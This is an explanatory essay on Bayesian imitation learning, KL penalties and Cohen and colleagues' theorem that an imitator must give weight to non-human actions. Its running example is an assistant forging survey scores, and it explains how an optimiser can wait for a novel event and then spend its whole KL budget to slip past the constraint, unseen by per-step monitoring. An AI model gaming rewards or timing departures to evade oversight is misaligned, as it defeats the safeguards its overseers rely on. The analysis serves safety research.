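# Why a Bayesian imitator of humans must give weight to actions no human has taken

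## What is a Bayesian imitator, and why do its smallest probabilities matter?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from a record of someone else's actions. Engineers train the system to predict what the person would do next, and it then acts by sampling from its predictions. A language model trained on human writing is an imitator in this broad sense, since it predicts the next word a person would write.

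A Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of many candidate explanations of the person's behaviour, giving more weight to those that have fitted the record better. This is about as careful as prediction gets, but Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) describe an awkward consequence in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward). In a new situation, some of the surviving explanations predict actions the person would never take, so the imitator must give those actions some probability. These probabilities are usually small, and whether they matter depends on how someone uses the imitator.

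### A support worker and three hypotheses

For example, a company that sells home routers might train an assistant on years of chats between its customers and one support worker. The worker is the *demonstrator*, though a whole team could also fill this role. The assistant is the *imitator*. Given the history, meaning every message and reply so far, it outputs a probability for each reply the demonstrator might send next. This probability is the imitator's *credence* in that reply.

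A *policy* is a rule that gives a probability to each action after each possible history. The worker presumably follows some policy, but the company does not know it. If the company knew it, there would be no need for imitation learning, as Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda remark in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). So the imitator works with *hypotheses*, which are candidates for the worker's policy. The *prior weight* of a hypothesis is the probability the imitator gives it before seeing any transcripts, and its *posterior weight* is the probability it has afterwards.

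Suppose the company refunds routers for 30 days, and now and then a customer asks later than that. The record holds three such late requests. The worker refused the first two and offered the third customer store credit. The imitator considers only three hypotheses about late requests:

| | Refuse | Offer credit | Pass to manager | Prior weight | Posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
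| Lenient | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.300 |
| Cautious | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.033 |
| **Mixture** | **0.667** | **0.317** | **0.017** | | |

To get the posterior weights, the imitator multiplies each prior weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the three replies on record. The strict hypothesis gets 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.064, the lenient one 0.3 × (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.0288, and the cautious one 0.2 × (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.0032. Dividing each by their sum, 0.096, makes the weights add up to one. In symbols, with ν standing for a hypothesis, h for the history and ν(h) for the probability that ν gave to the recorded actions:

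w(ν|h) = w(ν) ν(h) / Σ w(ν′) ν′(h)

The imitator's prediction is then the average of what the hypotheses predict, weighted by posterior weight. This average is the *mixture*, written ξ:

ξ(a|h) = Σ w(ν|h) ν(a|h)

where a is an action and the sum runs over all the hypotheses. (Cohen and colleagues let each hypothesis predict the incoming messages as well as the replies. Predicting the replies is enough here.)

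The last column of actions shows the worker passing a late request to a manager, which the worker has never done and the two leading hypotheses rule out. The mixture still gives it a probability of 1 in 60, all of it from the cautious hypothesis, which has a posterior weight of 1/30 and gives the action a probability of 1/2. If the worker now refuses a fourth late request, the mixture's probability drops to 1 in 100, because the cautious hypothesis predicted the refusal less well than the strict one did. A hypothesis that had matched the strict one on every reply so far, and differed only about a situation that had not yet come up, would have lost no weight relative to it. In Cohen and colleagues' argument, hypotheses of this kind cause the problem.

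Small Bayesian imitators exist. *Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies* (2019) describes one whose hypotheses are policies built from small logical programs, with a prior that favours policies with fewer and simpler programs. The imitator keeps the full posterior over policies, and this performed modestly better than acting on the single most probable policy.

### The universal prior

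Three hypotheses are too few to model a real person. The broadest approach, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s, is to include every hypothesis that a computer program can express and give each program of length n bits a prior weight of 2^-n. These weights are called the *universal prior*.

A hypothesis's starting weight can be thought of as the chance of writing its program by tossing a coin for each bit. That chance is 2^-n for a program of n bits, so a short program is far more likely than a long one. The programs have to be in a code where no program is the beginning of another, or the weights could add up to more than one. Every computable hypothesis starts with a weight above zero, but one whose program is 10 bits longer than another's starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight, and one whose program is 20 bits longer starts with about a millionth.

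The *description length* of a thing, also called its Kolmogorov complexity and written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have a tiny description length, because a one-line loop prints them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a description length of about a million bits, because no program can do much better than listing them. A policy like "refuse every late request" has a short description, while one that reproduces a particular worker's moods, habits and half-remembered exceptions has a long one. Description lengths depend on the programming language, but changing the language shifts them all by at most a fixed amount, roughly the size of a translator between the two languages.

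In principle, a predictor using the universal prior can learn to predict nearly anything. If the data come from a computable rule, which may involve chance, its predictions become accurate once it has seen enough data. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates this result. Complicated patterns take more data to learn than simple ones.

No computer can do this calculation exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and no general procedure can tell which of them will eventually produce an output and which will run forever. A computer can approach the right answer from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but we can never tell how close it is. Practical versions restrict the set of models. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised learning agents, points to context-tree weighting, which mixes only models that look back a limited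 number of steps and weights them by their complexity.

Cohen and colleagues concede that this makes their central algorithm unrealistic. They argue that the universal prior is a formal stand-in for extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure there is a reason to watch for the same failure in real systems as those systems become more careful. That inference needs evidence from real systems, not just mathematics.

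### Sampling and optimising

In the support assistant example, the customer fills in a short satisfaction survey at the end of each chat. Suppose the imitator gives a probability of one in a million to a reply in which the assistant fills in the survey itself, with top marks, which the worker never did and never would do.

If the company only samples from the imitator, this hardly matters. At 500 chats a day, the assistant would fill in a survey about once every five and a half years, and ordinary mistakes would do far more damage.

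Now suppose the company wants something better than its support worker, and trains a second system by reinforcement learning to get high survey scores. The score is an imperfect measure of what the company wants, which is customers with working routers, so the engineers penalise the second system for departing from the imitator. The imitator then serves as the *base policy*. The penalty is meant to make the second system look for improvements only among things the worker might plausibly have done.

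Such a safeguard needs a measure of departure, and the usual one is the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler). For a new policy π and a base policy ξ it is

KL(π‖ξ) = Σ π(a) ln( π(a) / ξ(a) )

To compute the KL divergence of the new policy from the base policy, we divide each action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the base policy, take the logarithm, and average over the actions the new policy takes. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is 0.693 nats. Engineers can subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward or set a limit on the total, called a *KL budget*.

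How much does it cost, then, to make an unlikely behaviour certain? Let p be the total probability that the base policy gives to all the courses of action that count as the behaviour. The cheapest way to guarantee the behaviour is to discard everything else and keep the base policy's own proportions among what remains. Every remaining course of action then becomes 1/p times likelier than before, so the logarithm is ln(1/p) for each of them, and the average is ln(1/p) too. Any other policy that guarantees the behaviour costs this much plus its own divergence from the cheapest one, and a KL divergence is never negative. So the price is exactly

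ln(1/p) nats.

A behaviour to which the imitator gives probability 1 in 100 carries a penalty of 4.6 nats. The penalty is 10 nats at one in 22,026, 13.8 at one in a million, and 20 at one in about 485 million. It grows with the logarithm of the rarity, so making a behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9 nats. An optimiser can also lower the penalty by doing the behaviour only some of the time. If the imitator gives filling in the survey a probability of one in a million, doing it in half of all chats carries a penalty of about 6.2 nats per chat.

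When an optimiser repeats a behaviour, the penalty is often smaller after the first time, because the Bayesian imitator keeps learning from the history, including the part the optimiser has produced. In the refund example, passing the first late request to a manager incurs a penalty of ln 60, or 4.1 nats. The strict and lenient hypotheses gave that action zero probability, so a single instance eliminates them. The cautious hypothesis then has all the weight, and the penalty for passing the next request to a manager is only ln 2, or 0.7 nats.

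The calculation changes slightly when the KL divergence is penalised rather than limited by a budget. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert derives the best policy for an objective of reward minus β times the KL divergence. This policy multiplies the base policy's probability for each response by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. A behaviour with a base probability of one in a million therefore becomes as likely as everything else combined once its reward is higher by β × 13.8, assuming the alternatives all score about the same. Lambert mentions a β of 0.05 in one open-source training library. With that β and a survey score that runs from 0 to 1, a lead of 0.69 would be enough. Whether forged surveys would have that large a lead depends on how unhappy the real customers are.

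Only a probability of exactly zero would rule out a behaviour, because the penalty would then be infinite. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, language models usually give single tokens (words or pieces of words) probabilities above zero, although whole sequences can be extremely improbable.

Even a very accurate imitator can be a much less safe base policy than the worker in person, because KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. Training keeps the divergence of the worker from the imitator small, but the penalty uses the divergence of the new policy from the imitator. Suppose the imitator matches the worker perfectly except that it gives a one-in-a-million credence to forging the survey. The divergence of the worker from the imitator is about a millionth of a nat, which is superb by the standard used in training.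 The divergence of a survey-forging optimiser is 13.8 nats from the imitator but infinite from the worker. Cohen and colleagues prove the general point with a similarly small example, in which two policies are both as close as one likes to the base policy while the divergence of one from the other is infinite. A system can therefore stay within its allowance and still do something that the penalty would have forbidden if it had been applied to the real demonstrator.

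### How common is the KL penalty now?

Developers have tuned many language models by reinforcement learning with this kind of penalty, using a model trained on human text and example answers as the base policy. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models were tuned this way, and the published version, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), kept the sentence, but it is no longer true. In December 2025, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues still called the penalty ubiquitous in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), but the developers of a leading Chinese open model reported in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that weakening or omitting the penalty could improve results in areas such as mathematics. In February 2026, the GLM-5 team reported in *GLM-5* (2026) that they had removed it from their training for reasoning to speed up learning.

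Lambert sees the penalty disappearing from training recipes for agents (models that use tools over many steps) and lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the models trained without it. The penalty remains standard where the reward comes from a learned model of human preferences, which is how the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it. For reasoning tasks, *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that keeping the penalty made long training runs more stable. These are all published recipes, so they don't show whether the makers of the leading closed models use the penalty.

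A training recipe with no penalty does not explicitly discourage unusual behaviour. Such behaviour may still be limited because, according to findings Lambert cites, reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to settle on solutions near the model's starting point.

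## When must an imitator give a positive probability to an action it has never seen?

In the refund example, the mixture gave some probability to passing a late request to a manager only because one of the three hypotheses did. So whether an unseen action gets any probability depends on which hypotheses the imitator considers. We can work out the general rule without the universal prior.

The mixture is a sum of terms w(ν|h) ν(a|h), none of which can be negative. The sum is zero only if every term is zero. For any single hypothesis ν, then,

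ξ(a|h) ≥ w(ν|h) ν(a|h).

If a hypothesis has a tenth of the posterior weight and gives an action a probability of 1 in 100, the mixture gives that action at least 1 in 1,000, whatever the other hypotheses predict.

A hypothesis has zero posterior weight if its prior weight was zero or if it gave zero probability to something the demonstrator then did. Either way, its weight stays zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old weight by the probability the hypothesis gave the new data. Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesian defeat of certainties*, makes a similar point that ordinary updating can never reduce certainty. Rescorla's example is a scientist who updates on an experimental result and later learns that an assistant had misreported it. Similarly, if someone logs another employee's reply under the worker's name, and the best hypothesis about the worker gave that reply zero probability, the imitator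 permanently loses that hypothesis.

### Should a possible action ever get zero?

Many Bayesians think a careful reasoner should avoid assigning probabilities of zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley would give a small probability, perhaps one in a million, to the moon being made of green cheese. If we gave it zero, we would still not believe it after astronauts came back with samples of the cheese. Philosophers call the norm *regularity*, and in its usual form it requires a credence above zero in anything that is possible.

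Abner Shimony and John Kemeny defended regularity in 1955 with an argument about betting. Suppose someone gives zero credence to the worker passing a late request to a manager. That person should see nothing wrong with a bet they cannot win, which costs them $1,000 if the worker does pass it on and pays nothing otherwise, because they calculate an expected loss of zero. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, it is debatable how bad this is, since the loss is only possible, while the usual betting arguments involve a guaranteed loss.

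"Possible" is also hard to define. In *Regularity Reformulated*, Tang finds problems with defining it as consistent with logic, true in some possible world, or compatible with what the person knows or believes. Under the first two definitions, it would be irrational to be certain of one's own existence. Under the last, we could be certain that no asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BCE merely because we believe it.

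The philosopher Alan Hájek, in *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?*, rejects regularity as a requirement of rationality. A common counterexample is an infinitely fine dart thrown at random at a line. The dart must land somewhere, but there are so many points that each has probability zero. Some defenders reply that each point should get an infinitesimal probability, smaller than any ordinary positive number. In a talk, *Staying Regular?*, Hájek describes an arms race in which opponents can always answer with a larger set of possibilities, and he credits Alexander Pruss with proving that they can.

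I don't think the dart does much damage here.

An imitator chooses among finitely many symbols at each step. Cohen and colleagues let it consider infinitely many hypotheses, as long as they can be numbered one by one. Every hypothesis can then have a positive weight, for example 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, says that the infinite cases philosophers discuss most do not come up in scientific practice.

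Once someone has chosen the imitator's hypotheses and their prior weights, arithmetic determines whether it must give an unseen action a positive probability. This doesn't depend on regularity, which is only a reason to choose the hypotheses and weights broadly and sets no lower limit on the probabilities. A credence of 1 in 10^300 would satisfy regularity, and an optimiser that made the behaviour certain would then have a KL divergence of 691 nats from the imitator.

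### A new action in a familiar situation

Suppose the worker's replies to late requests fall into k kinds, and the imitator starts with no idea how often the worker uses each. It spreads its prior evenly over all possible policies, where a policy is a way of dividing the probability among the k kinds. Any single policy then has a prior weight of exactly zero, just as a dart has zero probability of hitting any exact point on a line. But the imitator averages over ranges of policies, and these have positive weight.

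Pierre-Simon Laplace solved the case of two kinds in the eighteenth century. Say the worker has refused all n late requests so far. A policy that refuses with probability p gave this record a probability of p^n, so the imitator weights each policy by p^n and averages the chance of something other than a refusal:

∫ p^n (1 − p) dp / ∫ p^n dp = 1/(n + 2),

where p runs from 0 to 1. With k kinds of reply, each kind that has not yet occurred gets 1/(n + k). If there are five kinds, that is 1 in 8 after three requests, 1 in 100 after 95, and about one in a million after a million. Data do shrink the credence here, although ten times as many requests add only about 2.3 nats to an optimiser's penalty.

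Laplace's rule needs a list of the possible actions, and the probabilities it gives depend heavily on the length of that list. If we count every distinct text as a separate reply and allow a billion of them, then after a million requests the rule still puts more than 99% of the probability on texts the worker has never sent.

The Good-Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and was published by I. J. Good in 1953, needs no list of possible kinds. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind as the share of observations whose kind has occurred exactly once. This works because a reply removed at random from the record is new relative to the rest exactly when it was the only one of its kind. If 2,000 of 100,000 recorded replies are the only ones of their kind, the chance that the next reply will be of a new kind is about 2%. The typical error shrinks roughly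 in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, whatever the underlying distribution.

For any fixed distribution over separate kinds, the chance of seeing a new kind falls towards zero as observations accumulate, though it can fall slowly when there are many rare kinds. Good-Turing estimates how often the worker will actually do something new, but not which new replies the worker will send. An imitator that cannot tell which unseen replies the worker would send therefore has to spread the 2% over many that the worker never would.

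### Calibrated language models and invented facts

A theorem about language models involves the same difficulty. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) study models that are *calibrated*, meaning roughly that the statements a model produces with a given probability have that same probability, on average, in the text it learned from. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30% of the days forecast to have a 30% chance of rain.

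Kalai and Vempala consider arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday and where. Suppose all the training text is true, and half of the lunch posts report a lunch that no other post mentions. By the Good-Turing estimate, about half of future lunch posts will report lunches that are not in the training data, so a calibrated model must put about half of its probability on unseen lunches. Nothing in the training data distinguishes the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that half goes to lunches that never happened.

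In its simplest form, the result holds for at least 99% of training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. It applies to any learning algorithm, Bayesian or otherwise. It does assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, given the training data. This fails for people who eat the same lunch every day, because a model can learn their habits. Nor does the theorem require errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or about facts that appear many times.

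*Innovation* (2026) separates the claim that some hallucination is unavoidable from the claim about how often it happens. Calibration makes hallucination unavoidable only when the probability of unseen facts exceeds an error term, which depends on the number of facts relative to the number of unseen statements. If nearly every fact appears several times in training, the bound may not guarantee any hallucination.

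*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". If a fifth of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, we should expect a model with no further training to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. With 100 million training examples and 364 wrong dates for each person, correction terms lower the bound from 20% to about 18%, minus any miscalibration. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues also prove that a calibrated algorithm can get close to this error rate, so the bound could not be much higher.

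Some systems can avoid these errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed set of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would predict human text poorly, because people state facts that are missing from its database.

The theorem confirms that an imitator sometimes has to give probability to things no human has said in order to predict well. It does not determine how much probability goes to an action as odd as a forged survey. A wrong birthday looks just like a right one, but the worker's past behaviour may give the imitator good reason to think a forged survey less likely than other unseen replies.

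### A new situation

So far we have assumed that the next request comes from the same source as those on record. Now suppose a customer writes that the router is on fire, which no customer has reported before. The imitator considers three hypotheses about how the worker will reply. The careful hypothesis, with a weight of 0.9, predicts an instruction to unplug the router. The bureaucratic one, with 0.09, predicts a request for the order number. The careless one, with 0.01, predicts an instruction to leave the router on and wait, which the real worker would never give.

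Suppose also that the three hypotheses give identical probabilities to every reply in an ordinary chat. Each ordinary chat then multiplies all three weights by the same number, and this number cancels when the imitator rescales the weights to add up to one. The careless hypothesis keeps its weight of 0.01 however many chats there are. The table compares this with Laplace's rule for five kinds of reply, supposing for simplicity that every recorded chat is a late request:

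| Late requests on record | Credence in one unseen reply to a late request | Credence in "leave it on" after a fire report |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.067 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |

If the record included a single fire report in which the worker told the customer to unplug the router, the careless hypothesis would have a weight of zero. But that requires data from the new situation itself, and there may always be other situations the record does not cover.

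The credence can also shrink without any fire reports, if the hypotheses differ about ordinary chats. Suppose the careless hypothesis gives each ordinary reply a probability 1% lower than the careful one does. After 1,000 replies, its weight relative to the careful one has fallen by a factor of about 23,000. This seems a reasonable way to learn about people, since someone who is careful with refunds is probably careful with fires. However, a broad set of hypotheses will also include one that matches the careful hypothesis in every ordinary chat and is careless only about fires. Ordinary chats give no evidence against it, so everything depends on its prior weight. (This is a simple switching hypothesis, one that predicts human behaviour until a stated event and something else afterwards.)

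Whether a situation counts as new also depends on the hypotheses. Every chat is new in some respect, such as the date or the customer's name, but this doesn't matter if all the hypotheses ignore such details. An imitator that kept a separate Laplace count for each type of request would have no data on fires, so it would give each of the five kinds of reply a probability of 1 in 5. If it kept one count for all requests, it would give very little probability to any reply it had never seen, but it would also answer a fire report by refusing a refund.

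### Excluding an action

An unseen action gets zero probability exactly when the hypotheses that allow it have zero total posterior weight. Data sometimes eliminate those hypotheses. For example, if every hypothesis predicts one fixed reply to all late requests, a single refusal eliminates every hypothesis that predicts a different reply. In a new situation, there are no data to eliminate hypotheses directly, so an unseen action usually gets zero probability only if the engineers exclude it.

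An imitator's designers can choose a set of hypotheses that all exclude the action. For example, if an assistant can only pick from 40 approved messages, no hypothesis about its next message needs to allow for it filling in a survey. Alternatively, the designers can start with a broad set and give zero prior weight to every hypothesis that ever lets the assistant fill in a survey. The two methods are mathematically equivalent because a hypothesis with zero prior weight never affects a prediction. Both make the KL penalty for the excluded action infinite, which is what a company worried about forged surveys would want.

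The second method requires someone to describe the unwanted behaviour in advance. A rule against filling in the survey is easy enough to write, but it would not stop the assistant from promising customers refunds in return for top marks. A rule against every such trick would be much harder to write.

Exclusion also causes a problem when the demonstrator does something unexpected. Suppose the refund example had no cautious hypothesis, and the worker passed a late request to a manager. The strict and lenient hypotheses both gave this action zero probability, so Bayes' rule would divide zero by zero, leaving the imitator's posterior weights undefined. The standard measure of error in training, the average of −ln(probability) over the recorded text, is infinite if the model gave zero probability to anything that occurred. Ordinary training therefore pushes models away from such zeros.

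The imitator fails less severely when its remaining hypotheses allow the event but give it far too little probability. Suppose they all give at most a 1% probability to the worker passing a request to a manager, and the company then tells the worker to pass on every late request. Even after the worker has done so a thousand times, the imitator gives at most a 1% probability to the worker passing on the next late request, because none of its hypotheses gives a higher one.

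Philosophers have proposed ways to update after an event of probability zero. Rescorla uses Andrei Kolmogorov's more general definition of conditional probability, while Hájek would treat conditional probabilities as basic. In these approaches, the ordinary probabilities do not determine what to believe after the "impossible" event, so someone has to specify those beliefs separately. Earman, in *Believing the Unbelievable*, judges that the repairs proposed so far bring only temporary relief.

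The company might gladly give some actions zero probability. If the worker started forging surveys, the company would not want the assistant to copy that, and it would lose little if the imitator failed to predict it. But a company that had never thought of passing a difficult request to a manager might exclude that action by accident, and the assistant could then never learn it from the worker.

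## How much probability does a universal prior reserve for non-human behaviour?

In the fire example, the credence in "leave it on" stayed at 1 in 100 because we had given the careless hypothesis that weight. With the universal prior, we can't choose the weights this way, because each hypothesis is a program whose length determines its prior weight. This includes switching hypotheses, which predict human behaviour until some event and different behaviour afterwards.

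Cohen and colleagues use this to derive a lower limit on the imitator's credence in the new behaviour. If adding a switch to a program that predicts the human takes Δ extra bits, then once the event has occurred for the first time, that credence must be at least 2^-Δ, however much the imitator has learned about the human. Their Theorem 1 applies this to policies that come close to maximising some score, and puts an upper limit on such a policy's KL divergence from the imitator.

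### Adding a switch to a program

Take any program s that predicts the support worker's replies. Let E be an event, such as a customer reporting that the router is on fire. Let φ be some other policy, such as filling in the satisfaction survey with top marks in every chat. Now build a second program, s′, which works like this:

- If E has not occurred anywhere in the history, run s.
- If E has occurred, run φ.

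This program has to contain s, a test for E, the policy φ, and some instructions that join them. K(E) is the length of the shortest program that reads a history and decides whether E has occurred, so E must be something a program can detect in the record. (A worker's private decision to resign would not count until it showed up in a chat.) K(φ) is the description length of φ. The joining instructions take some number of bits d, which is the same for every s, E and φ. There is no need for separators, because no program in this code is the beginning of another, and so the computer can tell where each part ends. Altogether, s′ is longer than s by at most

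Δ = K(E) + K(φ) + d bits.

Each extra bit halves the prior weight, so s′ starts with at least 2^-Δ times the weight of s.

Until the first fire report, s and s′ give identical probabilities to everything the worker does, so the ratio of their weights doesn't change. The fire report doesn't change it either, because in the proof, Cohen and colleagues keep one set of weights for predicting actions and another for predicting what comes in from outside, and only the worker's replies affect the first set. When the report arrives, s′ still has at least 2^-Δ times the weight of s, and s′ now predicts φ.

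We need to sum over all programs because any particular s might have a tiny weight. Every program has a switching version, and the posterior weights of all the programs add up to one, so the weights of their switching versions add up to at least 2^-Δ.

We can check this on the three hypotheses about late refund requests. Suppose Δ is 10 bits, so each switching version starts with 1/1,024 of the weight of its original. As before, we multiply each starting weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the three replies on record:

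| Hypothesis | Starting weight | Probability given to the record | Product | Product for the switching version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.5 | 0.128 | 0.0640 | 0.0000625 |
| Lenient | 0.3 | 0.096 | 0.0288 | 0.0000281 |
| Cautious | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.0032 | 0.0000031 |
| **Total** | | | **0.0960** | **0.0000938** |

The data have moved a lot of weight from the cautious hypothesis to the strict one, and exactly the same has happened among the switching versions. Their total is still 1/1,024 of the total for the originals. If a customer now reports a fire, the six hypotheses together give the forged survey a credence of at least 1 in 1,025. (The universal prior also includes switching versions of the switching versions, and these bring the figure up to 1 in 1,024.)

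In symbols, if E has just occurred for the first time in the history h, then

ξ(a|h) ≥ 2^-Δ φ(a|h).

Here a can be a single action or a whole course of action, with the outside world's responses held fixed.

This bound does not depend on how complex the human is. A program that predicts a real person might need billions of bits, but s and s′ both contain all of them, so they cancel. The bound also does not depend on whether the imitator has found the right hypothesis about the worker. If it has learned the worker's policy almost perfectly, most of the weight on switching hypotheses is on ones that matched that policy almost perfectly until the fire.

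The proof needs the universal prior only for the number 2^-Δ. If every hypothesis of another Bayesian imitator has its own switching version, with at least a fraction c of the original's weight, the same sum shows that the imitator's credence in φ is at least c. A designer could avoid this bound by leaving out switching hypotheses, but people do switch. For instance, the company might order the worker to pass every late request to a manager from the first of March. Before March, the worker's recorded replies fit both this switch and a switch to forging surveys, because neither has happened yet. Under the universal prior, only the lengths of their programs separate the two.

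### The theorem for a policy that maximises a score

So far, φ could be any policy a program can carry out. In Theorem 1, φ is a policy that nearly maximizes some *utility function* U, a rule that scores each complete history up to a fixed final step. For the router company, U might be the sum of the survey scores over the next 10,000 chats.

The *value* of a policy is the score we should expect if the policy chose the replies and the customers responded as the imitator's mixture predicts. Let V* be the highest value that any policy could reach from the current history h. The theorem says that for every target v below V*, there is a policy whose value is above v and whose KL divergence from the imitator, over everything from now until the final step, is less than

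d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ(h)) bits.

(The preprint divides this sum by log 2, which raises a units problem discussed below.) The divergence is a worst case, so the limit holds whatever the customers write.

K(E) has the same role as before. The policy φ is now "search for replies that score highly under U", so K(φ) splits into several parts. The constant d covers the search procedure, which is the same for every score, and the joining instructions. K(U) is the number of bits needed to specify the score, which may be small if the history records the score as a number and U only has to add it up.

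The last term, K(vξ(h)), is there because the program needs a suitable target value written into it. No program can compute the best policy exactly, but a program can produce estimates that rise towards a policy's true value the longer it runs. It can therefore search until it finds a policy whose estimate is above the target, and then stop. If the target is higher than any policy can attain, the search never ends.

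The true value involves dividing by ξ(h), the probability that the mixture gave to the history so far. The program can only approach ξ(h) from below as well, and its estimate of the quotient can fall as its estimate of ξ(h) rises. Cohen and colleagues avoid the division by having their program work with values multiplied by ξ(h). The program's target must therefore be vξ(h), and K(vξ(h)) is the number of bits it takes to write that target down.

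For a long history, the target is tiny, perhaps around 2^-1,000,000, but a tiny number can have a short description, as this one does. Rounding the target down to a power of two loses at most half of the attainable value, and specifying ten more binary digits brings the loss below 0.1%. A standard code describes a whole number n in about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits, plus a constant, so an exponent of a million takes about 29 bits. With the ten digits, the whole term is about 39 bits, or 27 nats. An exponent ten times as large would add about 4 bits.

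This penalty is noticeable and grows with the history, though very slowly. It applies only when φ has to search for a policy that meets a target. "Always fill in the survey with top marks" has no target, so the simpler bound with K(φ) applies.

The theorem shows that a KL budget larger than the bound allows an optimiser to get nearly the highest possible score. It does not show that the optimiser will behave badly. Whether such a score is bad depends on U. If only customers with working routers gave high survey scores, the company would have no reason to object to them.

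The bound also applies to the exact mixture, which no computer can calculate. Cohen and colleagues define an optimiser that uses a computable approximation. They show that as the approximation improves and the optimiser gets more computing time, the KL constraint becomes weak when new events occur, so better imitation does not restore the protection.

### Why the cost does not recur at every step

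Even if φ departs from human behaviour in every chat, the total penalty, measured as its KL divergence from the mixture, is at most Δ bits. This is because the bound applies to the probability of the whole course of action. However long the course is, φ makes it at most 2^Δ times as likely as the mixture does.

As with the refund requests, the penalty shrinks because the imitator learns from the optimiser's own actions. Suppose that Δ is 10 bits, the switching hypotheses have 1/1,024 of the weight when the fire report comes in, and φ sends one particular reply in every chat from then on. Suppose too that all the other hypotheses give that reply a probability of 1% each time:

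| Chat after the event | Weight of the switching hypotheses | Mixture's probability for φ's reply | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 4.51 |
| 2 | 0.089 | 0.098 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 0.907 | 0.908 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

After four chats the optimiser has accumulated 6.93 nats (ln 1,024), and the remaining chats add almost nothing. Without the switching hypotheses, each chat would add 4.6 nats, for a total of 460 over a hundred chats.

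The first reply accounts for slightly less than 4.6 nats, even though the switching hypotheses have hardly any weight yet. In effect, the optimiser starts by relying on the small probability that ordinary hypotheses assign to the reply. Two such replies in a row are so unlikely under the ordinary hypotheses that most of the weight shifts to the switching hypotheses.

An optimiser can also choose when to use its budget. The KL divergence over a long stretch is the divergence up to some point plus the expected divergence after it. So the optimiser can copy the imitator exactly, using none of its budget, until an event occurs that has a short description and has never happened before. It then has its whole budget left for φ. Cohen and colleagues note that this works if the score does not require urgent action. The strategy also depends on new events continuing to occur, as discussed in the next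 section.

Engineers who look only at the average penalty per word or per chat could miss such a change. In the example, the average is 1.7 nats over 4 chats and 0.007 nats over 1,000 chats, although the assistant has sent φ's reply every time. This is why Cohen and colleagues recommend that people who tune language models consider the total KL divergence.

### Bits, nats and a factor of two

In nats, the limit of Δ bits is 0.693Δ.

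The preprint instead gives the limit as Δ divided by log 2, when it should be Δ multiplied by log 2. The two are equal with logarithms to base 2, because log 2 is then one. With natural logarithms, which the preprint uses in its experiments, the printed limit is 1.443Δ, a little over twice the correct figure. The theorem is still true as printed, since any divergence below the smaller limit is also below the larger one. The abstract of the version published in July 2025 describes the result in words and gives no bound.

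| Δ in bits | Credence in φ is at least | Price is at most (nats) | Limit as printed, with natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 10.4 | 21.6 |
| 29 | 1 in 537 million | 20.1 | 41.8 |
| 100 | 8 × 10^-31 | 69.3 | 144 |
| 500 | 3 × 10^-151 | 347 | 721 |

A budget of 20 nats covers switches of up to about 29 bits, but an engineer relying on the printed limit could conclude that it is certain to cover only those of up to about 14 bits. The imitator may give a 29-bit switch some 30,000 times less credence than a 14-bit one.

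The credence figures are minimums, and the penalties are maximums. Many programs of different lengths carry out the same policy, and many different events may occur for the first time at the same moment. Each combination of program and event adds some weight. Ordinary hypotheses about the human may also give φ's actions some probability, as they did in the last table. The proof counts only one family of hypotheses, so the real penalty may be well below the bound.

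### Could the constants be too large to matter?

The obvious objection is that nobody knows how large Δ is. A credence of 1 in 32,768, which may sound worrying, corresponds to only 15 bits, less than two characters of ordinary computer text at 8 bits each. Even 500 bits is only about 62 characters, or roughly one line of code. A line such as "if there has been a fire report, fill in the survey, otherwise imitate the worker" takes more than that, and it also needs code for recognising a fire report and finding the survey. If all this takes 10,000 bits, the guaranteed upper bound is 6,931 nats, which is too high to worry anyone who sets a budget of 20 nats.

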